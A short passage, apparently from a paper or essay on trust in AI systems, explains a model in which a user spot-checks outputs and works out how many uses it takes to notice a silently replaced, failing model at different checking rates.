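Even a good signal becomes outdated when the system behind it changes, so how long it stays useful depends on how easily trustors can check the system again. Bashir and colleagues include in their model a type of user who checks every result until several in a row have been good, then checks only occasionally, and returns to checking everything after a bad one. If this user switches to checking one result in ten after three good ones, and the results stay good, they make about 13 checks in 100 uses. If the developer then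 replaces the model, without telling users, with one that fails every time, the user finds out after about ten uses on average. If checking takes so much effort that the user checks only one result in a hundred, finding out takes about a hundred uses.
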